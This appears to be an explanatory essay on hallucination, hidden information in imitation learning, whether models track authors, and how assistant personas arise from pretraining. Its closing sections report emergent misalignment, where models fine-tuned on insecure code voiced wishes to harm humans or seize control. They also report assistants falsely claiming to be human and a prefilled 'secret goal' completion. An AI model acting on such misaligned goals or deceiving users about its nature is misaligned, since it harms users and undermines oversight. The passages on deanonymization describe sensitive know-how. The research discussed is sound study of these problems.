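Suppose a biography begins "The engraver Agnes Pike was born on", and nothing in the training data gives her birthday. The biographer knows the date, but a model that has only the text can do no better than give each date a probability of about 1/365, for a loss of $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits on the real date. A date sampled from the model, such as "14 March", will be wrong about 364 times out of 365, but the sentence will sound as certain as the biographer's.

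The log loss discourages admissions of ignorance here, because biographers who don't know a date rarely start the sentence this way. Giving half the probability to "an unknown date" would add one bit to the loss on every real date. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either, because no date is much more probable than the others, and the model would only repeat an arbitrary one.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, so pretraining may not be the only cause of these errors.

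Agnes Pike has only one birthday, so a model that matched the corpus distribution exactly would get it right, provided that the source contains it and has no errors. The model spreads its probability over different dates because it learned from a limited sample of text, and more training data might reveal the right one. When a new diary entry begins "For lunch today I had", more data won't reveal what the diarist ate. Many people have written those words about different lunches, so even a model that matched the corpus distribution exactly would spread its probability over many foods.

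### Acting as though one had seen it

In *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), the AI researcher Leo Gao points out that sampling from such an average is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ at random, according to how likely it is, and then acting as the demonstrator would after observing that value. A cloned policy therefore guesses the missing fact and acts on the guess with the demonstrator's confidence.

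The same thing happens with questions. Suppose a support agent can see each customer's account and needs to ask for more details in only 5% of conversations. A model trained on the transcripts, which don't show the accounts, will also ask in 5% of conversations, even though it needs to ask in nearly all of them. In the other 95%, it will state an account balance or a delivery date that it has no way of knowing.

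In principle, developers could put everything the demonstrator knew into the context. Gao considers this impractical because so much information is implicit, and because the model fills in anything the developers forget without warning. He adds that an imitator can know more than its demonstrator. It will then ask for information it doesn't need and ignore it, to reach the decision a less informed person would have reached.

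Besides knowing facts that the text leaves out, an author may have skills that the model lacks. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit but is worse at arithmetic will use one too rarely. The numbers are all in the text, but the model can't do the calculations that the person could.

The miscalibration in Gao's title is in the text a model writes, which can express more confidence than the model's probabilities support. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is calibrated as a predictor, but the sentence it writes expresses far more confidence than that. Gao's claim is consistent with the common finding that base models are well calibrated, because that finding is about their predicted probabilities.

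### How often a calibrated model must be wrong

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out a minimum rate for such falsehoods. They assume that a model learns from $n$ independent documents, each with at most one fact, and that all the facts are true. The facts are arbitrary, like who ate what at which café, so the ones in the training data don't help predict the others. They also assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones.

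The result depends on $m$, the share of documents whose fact appears nowhere else in the training data. If 200 of 1,000 documents each contain a fact that none of the others has, then the next document will contain a new fact about 20% of the time. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Now group all statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if the average probability of each group in the source equals the one the model gives. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

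$$\text{falsehood rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3\rho}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements.

If unseen facts make up 20% of the source, a calibrated model has to assign about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

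The theorem doesn't apply to facts that a model can work out by a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. It also sets no minimum hallucination rate for facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications appear in several places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models have so often invented references. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

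In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that the falsehood rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which in some cases halved the falsehood rate. The model became less calibrated and moved further from the source, as the theorem predicts for a model that makes fewer false statements.

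Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, under similar assumptions, giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid falsehoods. The deciding factor is how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation. A model that produces any falsehoods must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, produce falsehoods. Calibration matters only because it forces a model to innovate when the training data is incomplete.

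Das and Srivastava also point out that "fact" means little in this framework. A statement is a fact if the source could produce it and a hallucination otherwise, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that could never appear there would be a hallucination. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out inference, although real models often combine things they have read. The theorems are therefore convincing about birthdays and lunches, but they don't show what share of a real model's errors has this cause.

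### Prompts and the option to say "I don't know"

The 2023 bound is weak for birthdays. With 364 false dates for each true one and a 99% guarantee, the term $3\rho/\delta$ is 3 / (0.01 × 364) ≈ 0.82, so the bound is useless unless more than 82% of birthdays appear only once. Kalai and colleagues improved on this in 2025, and also allowed for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid answer. If $m$ is now the share of training examples whose question gets a real answer exactly once, and $N$ is the number of examples, then with probability at least 99%

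$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; m - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - c$$

where $c$ measures miscalibration. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are one-offs, a calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong.

The 2025 paper also has a more general theorem, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and the other half are random falsehoods, and use the model as a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible falsehoods. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, then

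$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - c$$

Of the 365 possible dates for Agnes Pike's birthday, 364 are false, and the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It therefore misclassifies all the true statements, which make up half the test. The bound on its error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 0.997, and its actual error rate is 364/365, also about 0.997.

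Pretraining tends to make $c$ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its log loss, so training should correct the excess.

None of this makes falsehoods inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never produce a falsehood, although it would predict ordinary text very badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about their 2025 paper, also stresses that models can abstain. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a falsehood as small as we like. But it is answering an older argument from the theory of computation, and more data may not be enough in practice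 for facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

### Why exams reward the guess

A developer could use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1/365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining.

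They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

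*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, tested a simple way to detect guesses. Each of four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers, so it would look worse in a ranking by accuracy. The method suits hidden information well because a second sample usually reveals the model's uncertainty. For example, two dates drawn evenly from 365 agree only once in 365 times.

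### A choice that looks like evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, identified a further problem that begins after the guess. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in a box on the left or a box on the right. A demonstrator can see where the prize is and always opens the correct box. The recordings show only which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside.

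A model trained on these recordings gives each box a probability of one half, which is reasonable. If it then draws "left", it predicts with certainty that the prize is on the left, because everyone in the recordings who opened the left box found the prize. The real chance is still one half, because drawing a word at random reveals nothing about the boxes.

The mistake is to condition on an action when one should treat it as an intervention. To condition on an action is to treat it as something we have observed, and so as evidence about whatever led to it. If a neighbour leaves home with an umbrella, she has probably seen a forecast of rain. To intervene is to set the action ourselves. Picking up an umbrella without checking the forecast tells us nothing about the weather, although we can still learn from what happens next. In symbols, with "do" marking an intervention,

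$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{chose left}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize left} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{chose left})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Conditioning is the right method if the model is writing a whole document. It will write that someone opened the left box and found the prize, which matches the recordings. This becomes a problem when a real box has to be opened, or when a reader takes the text as a report about the world. For example, once a model has written that Agnes Pike was born on 14 March, it may add that she was a Pisces, which follows from the date and makes the invented biography look better researched.

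Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the demonstrator's, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes

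$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33$$

This is higher than the initial 0.20, even though the machine has just failed to pay. If the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, the factors of 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08. The researchers published three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three runs with conditioning settled on a wrong machine, while all three with interventions ended up mostly choosing the best one. Six runs prove little by themselves, but the calculation shows why the difference arises.

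In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are interventions, but a plain next-token predictor treats both as observations. Ortega and colleagues expect this to matter little unless the user's words leave the situation ambiguous, in which case they expect it to matter a great deal. They also warn about model-written text entering later training corpora. If someone publishes the invented biography of Agnes Pike, the next model will learn from it as though a biographer had looked up the date.

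### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model picks a box, and its choice goes into the record. An informed demonstrator then reveals which box they would have opened, and the model's loss depends on the probability it gave to that box. Because the model chose without seeing the prize, its choices have no connection with where the prize is. Over many rounds, a network trained this way learns to treat the outcomes, but not its own choices, as evidence.

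The procedure resembles DAgger, the earlier remedy for errors that build up. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner's predictions improve, but a larger model or more data does not remove the bias from hidden information.

Recorded text doesn't allow this kind of teaching. If the person in a recording chose left and the model chooses right, the recording can't show what would have happened next. A recording of someone choosing right is no substitute, because in that recording the prize was on the right. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone, and argued that it requires assumptions about what the demonstrators might have known.

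Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty because the model learns from the real results of its own actions. Gao likewise expects it to improve calibration, because overconfident agents earn less reward. He warns that the reward may not match what developers want, and that a common penalty for moving away from the cloned model applies to improvements in calibration as much as to any other change. He would prefer a penalty that is small for such improvements and large for other changes.

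An imitator can also mistake the cause of a demonstrator's actions when nothing important is hidden. Suppose a light on the dashboard comes on whenever a driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings well, but the network never starts braking by itself. It can see the road, but it relies on an effect of braking instead of the cause. De Haan and colleagues (2019) called this causal confusion. Swamy and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to Ortega's, in which the learner can't see some context at first but could work it out over time. Learners trained only on recordings tended to repeat their own earlier actions, as in the slot-machine runs that settled on the wrong machine. Learners that also trained on their own behaviour were better at recovering from a bad start.

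### Putting the thinking back

Another approach is to add what the authors left out. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a model that learns to infer the "latent thoughts" behind a text, meaning the missing background knowledge and the reasoning steps that led to each claim. The model then trains on these thoughts together with the text. The researchers hypothesize that this lets a model learn more from the same amount of data, and that the model gets better at inferring thoughts as it trains.

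If $q(z \mid x)$ is the probability of inferring thoughts $z$ from a text $x$, the new target is

$$P(x, z) = P(x)\, q(z \mid x)$$

Summing over all possible thoughts gives back $P(x)$, so the target for the text itself hasn't changed. But the model now also learns to produce the thoughts, which are a model's reconstructions rather than the author's own. Generating the thoughts and training on them both take extra computation.

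Reconstructing an author's thoughts should help most with things the author worked out. In a list that gives a product before its prime factors, a reconstructed thought could show the trial divisions, and the model could then carry out similar steps on a new number. Reconstruction can't recover what the author saw. For Pike's birthday, a plausible thought is that the biographer checked a parish register and found 14 March, but whoever reconstructs it already has the date from the finished sentence. A model that has to write the thought first, for someone whose birthday it doesn't know, might learn to invent the register entry as well as the date.

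Some researchers use rewards during pretraining instead of written thoughts. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes LoopRPT, a method for models that process the same text through repeated internal steps. LoopRPT treats predicting the next token as a reasoning task and uses reinforcement signals to get the useful reasoning done in fewer steps. The survey calls this line of work nascent.

Nobody demonstrates the intermediate reasoning in such methods, so the model can use any steps that lead to good predictions, including ones an author would not have used. The target for the text stays the same if the reward is minus the log loss, but changes if the model earns a point for each correct guess. Neither reward can supply facts that are missing from the text, such as what a diarist had for lunch.

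### Where the hidden facts fit

If we think of the model as trained to match a human author, we can explain why it sounds confident when it invents a birthday, since people who write such sentences usually know the date. But we would also expect the date to be right, and a model without the author's knowledge can't supply the right date.

Describing the model as imitating a population of authors works somewhat better, because a population can produce several continuations. This fits the diary well, since different people had different lunches, but it fits the birthday badly. A mixture of authors would produce 365 dates only if Agnes Pike's biographers split into 365 groups, each giving a different date, and they all agree. The model spreads probability across the dates because it lacks the information to identify the right one.

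The process view handles both cases best, because its hidden variable can include the date, the lunch or the position of the prize, along with how the author came to know it. It also distinguishes between what a model could infer from the text and what someone would have had to look up. But this view can mislead us if we treat modeling the process as a way of observing it. In the unfinished laboratory notebook, even with a perfect model of how the instrument works, a language model would only be sampling a plausible reading, and it would write the number down as though someone had measured it.

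## Do models keep track of who is writing?

A model that matched the corpus perfectly would continue a nurse's diary as the nurse would, but its text would not show how it did so. It might have inferred what kind of person was writing, or relied on something less personal, such as the website the diary came from, or only on which phrases tend to follow which. All three methods can give the same log loss. If the target is a population of authors, the model should represent authors, but if the target is the whole process that produced the text, it should represent any hidden cause that helps prediction.

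Researchers test whether a network keeps track of who is writing by examining its activations, the numbers it computes when predicting from the text. A linear probe is a separately trained classifier that predicts a property of the text or its author from a weighted sum of the activations. An activation intervention changes the activations while the network runs, to see whether its output changes. A probe alone is weak evidence that the network uses the property, because a network may contain information it never uses. A successful intervention is good evidence of use, but the property might still belong to a topic or a website rather than a person.

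### Skill in a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on the text of 16 million Lichess games, much as Zhang and colleagues did. The text did not include the players' ratings. He trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% of the time on a network of the same design with random parameters, so only the 21-point difference is evidence that training taught the model to estimate skill.

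To test whether the model used the estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He added this "skill vector" to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish. The table gives the larger model's win rate, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Start of the game | Model unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
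|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that a random opening looks like the work of weak players, so the model predicts weak moves from then on. As evidence, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Adding the skill vector recovered half of the lost win rate. Some of the remaining loss may have occurred because the positions were unlike any in the training data.

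This is strong evidence that the model uses an estimate of skill, but it is less clear whose skill. Chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so estimating each player's skill leads to nearly the same predictions as estimating one skill level for the whole game. Games between a strong player and a weak one would be a better test, because a model that tracks each player would need two estimates and have to switch between them at every move.

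The same network also represents the board, which is not a trait of either player. Probes identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy. When Karvonen erased a piece from the activations without changing the text, the share of the model's moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 40.5% to 92%.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

A model might learn about truth by learning which authors are reliable. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group sources and then answer a question on a new subject as a member of the reliable group would.

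They first tested Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe reading Alpaca's activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's weighted F1 score, which allows for most of Alpaca's answers being untruthful, was about 65%. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers, and its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions gave no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

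A simpler habit of answering "no" might explain part of this result. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, a clearer sign of a general change in the model.

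Their arithmetic experiment tests the explanation more directly. They trained small transformers on equations, each beginning with a token that named its author. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. If the two meanings were addition and subtraction, for example, an author would write either 5 or 1 for the numbers 3 and 2. In one corpus, some authors were usually right about every operator and others were usually wrong. In the other, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, so no group was reliable across all operators.

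The model was tested on an author who was usually right about three operators and had never used the fourth. After training on the first corpus, the model predicted that this author would be right about the fourth operator as well. After training on the second, it predicted a wrong answer, because the most similar author in the data was wrong about that operator. The model therefore based its prediction for an author on similar authors in the training data.

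Probes could also read both the right and the wrong answer from the activations, whoever the author was. For the least reliable author, a probe found the right answer 93% of the time and the answer to an unrelated operation 48% of the time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that suits the author. This is very close to how a mixture of authors would work, but the task was easier than reading a web page, because every line began with the author's name.

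### Traits that appear early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. For each trait, they had the model continue texts about a character, Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite. One text asked what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. The researchers added this vector to the model's activations and had another model score how strongly the resulting text showed the trait.

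Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier checkpoints could not write well enough for the method to work, so the traits may have been present sooner. The traits developed at different speeds. Evil levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

Early vectors also changed the behaviour of the finished, post-trained model, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Most of these findings held for a second model, Apertus-8B, but its evil vectors from before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect after post-training.

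These results show that next-token prediction alone produces representations of traits, and that changing them changes the text the model writes. They are weaker evidence that models track who is writing, because Alex is a character described by someone else. A gentle novelist can write a cruel character, and the vector for evil would presumably respond to the character. When extracted from descriptions of Alex, this vector also raised the evil score in other kinds of text, by 21.5 points out of 100 in dialogues and by 6.7 in stories. It may therefore encode something like "someone in this text behaves cruelly".

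Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that nobody has defined "persona" precisely, and they limit their claims to traits. If a persona is the set of traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's text, finding four directions separately does not show that the model combines them into a representation of one speaker.

### Hidden causes with no author

If models represent hidden causes of every kind, they should do so even when the text has no author. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with hidden Markov models, the kind of process with changing hidden states that Xie and colleagues assumed in their proof.

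One of their examples repeats a pattern of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and then either at random. A reader who starts in the middle does not know which of the three steps comes next. The reader's belief is a list $\eta$ of three probabilities, one for each step. After token $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This is the same inference as in a mixture of authors, except that the hidden cause can change as the text goes on.

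If the reader sees "01", the next token must be the random one. If the reader sees "10" instead, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The reader predicts 0 with probability one half in both cases, but the reader's beliefs about later tokens differ. After "01", the random token is always followed by a 0, while after "10", the next token reveals the reader's position in the pattern. A network that stored only its next-token predictions would treat the two cases alike.

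Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle. For another process with three states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this process and found that a linear map from its 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the pattern collapsed to a single point, so the fractal was not an artifact of fitting the map.

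For a third process, there were 36 possible beliefs about the hidden state, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). This is good evidence that the network had learned more than surface patterns. But the experiment used probes without interventions, and a process with a handful of states is much simpler than web text.

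Later work has extended this result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studied data produced jointly by several hidden processes and found that the network represented its belief about each process separately. A model trained on text might likewise represent the author and the page layout separately. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applied probes to Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary pretrained model, using prompts that contained only a sequence from a hidden Markov model. For all but one of the processes, the belief could be predicted more accurately from the model's activations than from the true next-token probabilities.

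Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text that was closer to real writing. He had the model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens he switched to one of the two neighbouring directions. He then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A probe on this transformer identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

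Jerpelea also trained a second student on text in which the direction could change to any of the other seven. On the original text, a probe on this student identified the direction correctly about 52% of the time. The two students did equally well up to the first change of direction in a document, so the first student's later advantage came from learning which directions follow which. The first student tracked the eight directions even though none of them corresponds to a person.

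For a model trained on ordinary web text, nobody knows the true hidden causes in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also scored well when he intervened on it, and it seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. Other candidates concerned formality or sentence structure.

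None of the candidates looked like a set of authors, but we can conclude little from this because the search only considered shapes with at most seven corners. A belief about which of a million people is writing would need a shape with a million corners. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

### How much of an author the text reveals

A model can track who is writing only as far as the text reveals it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. After software removed every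 place name it could detect, accuracy on location was still about 55%, down from about 86%.

The researchers supplied the correct answers by reading the profiles, so these figures measure agreement with careful readers, who may share a model's stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three texts by writers whose recorded ages didn't fit the stereotype. The models misjudged the writers' ages with unwarranted confidence, but three texts are too few to show how common this mistake is.

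Recent models can name individual writers, as well as infer attributes that many writers share. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether models could name an author from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. They were written by 3,342 people, so picking a name at random from a list of the reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

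Fable 5.2 identified writers more often when it had probably read more of their work. On Reddit, it named the writer of 69% of comments by users with over 500 recent posts in the same forum, but only 2% of those by users with none. Its own rating of how familiar a reviewer's name was predicted success even better. It identified no reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. The log loss favours this pattern because it gives little weight to people who wrote little.

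Subject matter explains part of the success. For 34 recent papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named a co-author in 12% of cases when given only five keywords and asked to suggest researchers in the field, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text and asked to name the author. Style also matters, since accuracy on a set of private reviews fell from about 41% to 15% after another model reworded them to disguise their authors.

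*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a different approach, in which models search through candidate profiles and judge whether two accounts belong to the same person. The models need less prior knowledge of the person because the evidence is in the profiles.

A model that can name an author on request may not use the author's identity when it predicts ordinary text. These models are finished assistants that can reason before answering. On Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, accuracy rose from 8% with the least reasoning to 38% with the most. Much of the inference may therefore not happen when a model simply continues a text.

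Desai and colleagues' imitation test is the best evidence of a link. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then tried to identify the user from its own imitations. It succeeded at least once for 74 of the 166 users it knew well and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 it neither knew nor recognised. The model seems to have information about individuals that it can use both to identify them from their writing and to imitate them from their names. But Opus 5.5 was judging its own imitations, so it could identify a user from a caricature that did not resemble the user's real comments.

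### Telling people apart from other causes

Of these findings, only those on naming and imitation suggest that models track individual people, mainly people who have written a lot. Skill, reliability and cruelty are traits that many people share, so the evidence for them fits a model that tracks types of author, or even types of text. The chess board and Jerpelea's planted directions suggest that models track hidden causes more generally, because neither is a fact about a person.

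An experiment could separate individuals from shared traits by giving each author a combination of habits that the habits taken singly do not predict. Suppose four authors write equal amounts:

| Author | Spelling | Dashes | Opinion of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | British | Spaced | For |
| B | British | Unspaced | Against |
| C | American | Spaced | Against |
| D | American | Unspaced | For |

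An author who uses British spelling is equally likely to be for or against, and so is one who uses spaced dashes. An author who does both must be author A, who is in favour. A model that treated each habit as separate evidence about the opinion would have a loss of 1 bit each time an author stated it, while a model that recognised the authors would have no loss. With thousands of authors and randomly assigned habits, no short rule could predict the opinions as well as knowing the authors would.

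An intervention could then show whether the model uses the combination. Researchers would find the direction in the activations that distinguishes spaced from unspaced dashes, and shift the activations toward unspaced dashes while the model continues a text by A. If the model stores the habits separately, only the dashes should change. If it combines them to identify an author, the opinion should change too, because British spelling with unspaced dashes indicates B.

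This would still not show that the model tracks people in particular, because the same table could describe four newspapers, each with its own house style and editorial line. The corpus would also need discussions in which several people write on one site, where a person's habits should stop at the next username but the site's habits should continue. If a model learned the habits of people and sites equally well from equal amounts of text, people would be one kind of hidden cause among others. If it learned people's habits faster, that would be evidence that its training or design favours them. This comparison is difficult with real web text because many people write on only a few sites, so their habits are easily confused with those of the sites.

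## What an AI assistant inherits from pretraining

A base model can already act as a rudimentary assistant. If the prompt is formatted as a conversation ending with a user's question, the model will continue with the other speaker's reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version in which the prompt opened with fourteen sample conversations where the assistant was helpful, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation. Post-training changes the model's parameters so that it replies this way without the samples.

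The three readings of the training target lead to different expectations about an AI assistant. If pretraining copies a human author, the assistant should have human traits, including some it has no use for. If pretraining copies a population of authors, the model can play many characters, and post-training makes one of them the usual speaker. Teaching the assistant one habit should then also give it other traits that people with that habit tend to have. If the target is the whole process behind the text, the model has no character of its own. It should answer as the corpus suggests an AI system in its position would, so its answers should depend heavily on what people and machines have written about AI.

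### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave the name "persona selection model" to an idea that Andreas, Janus and others had proposed earlier. On this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its corpus. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. The Assistant is a character whose words the model predicts, while the AI assistant is the whole system that people use. On this view, we should predict the system's behavior by asking what the character would do.

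The strictest version treats post-training as Bayesian inference about who the Assistant is. The calculation is the same as inferring a text's author, except that the evidence is the training examples and the result is stored in the parameters. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, and accept that post-training can probably teach a model things that no persona in the corpus knew.

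Part of their evidence is that assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such claims, so the most likely source is the human text in the corpus, as we would expect if pretraining copies human authors.

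Other inherited behaviour seems to come from what people have written about AI systems rather than from human habits. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reply themselves, as a private thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", the stock example of a bad goal in writing about AI takeovers. The opening they wrote presupposed a secret goal, so the answer isn't evidence that the model had one. But it does suggest that the model drew on writing about AI to fill in the character.

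### From insecure code to general misconduct

The persona selection model also predicts how training changes the Assistant. Training on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$ should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer $x$ with $y$.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained several assistants on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some answers expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users intend. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the conversations presented the insecure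 code as educational. Training on insecure code is therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect.

Wichers et al. and Tan et al. each later turned this into a remedy called inoculation prompting. They changed the user's request in the training examples to ask for the undesired behaviour. A model trained on the same insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the request explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks et al. compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

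We can explain how this could work by treating post-training as inference about the Assistant's character. Suppose that before the extra training, the Assistant is a hundred times as likely to be careless as malicious, and that a careless programmer leaves such a flaw in 30% of programs and a malicious one in 90%. Each flawed answer in the training data then triples the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than careless, so after five answers the odds are 243 to 100 that it is malicious. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer and a malicious one are about equally likely to supply it, so the answer hardly changes the odds between those two.

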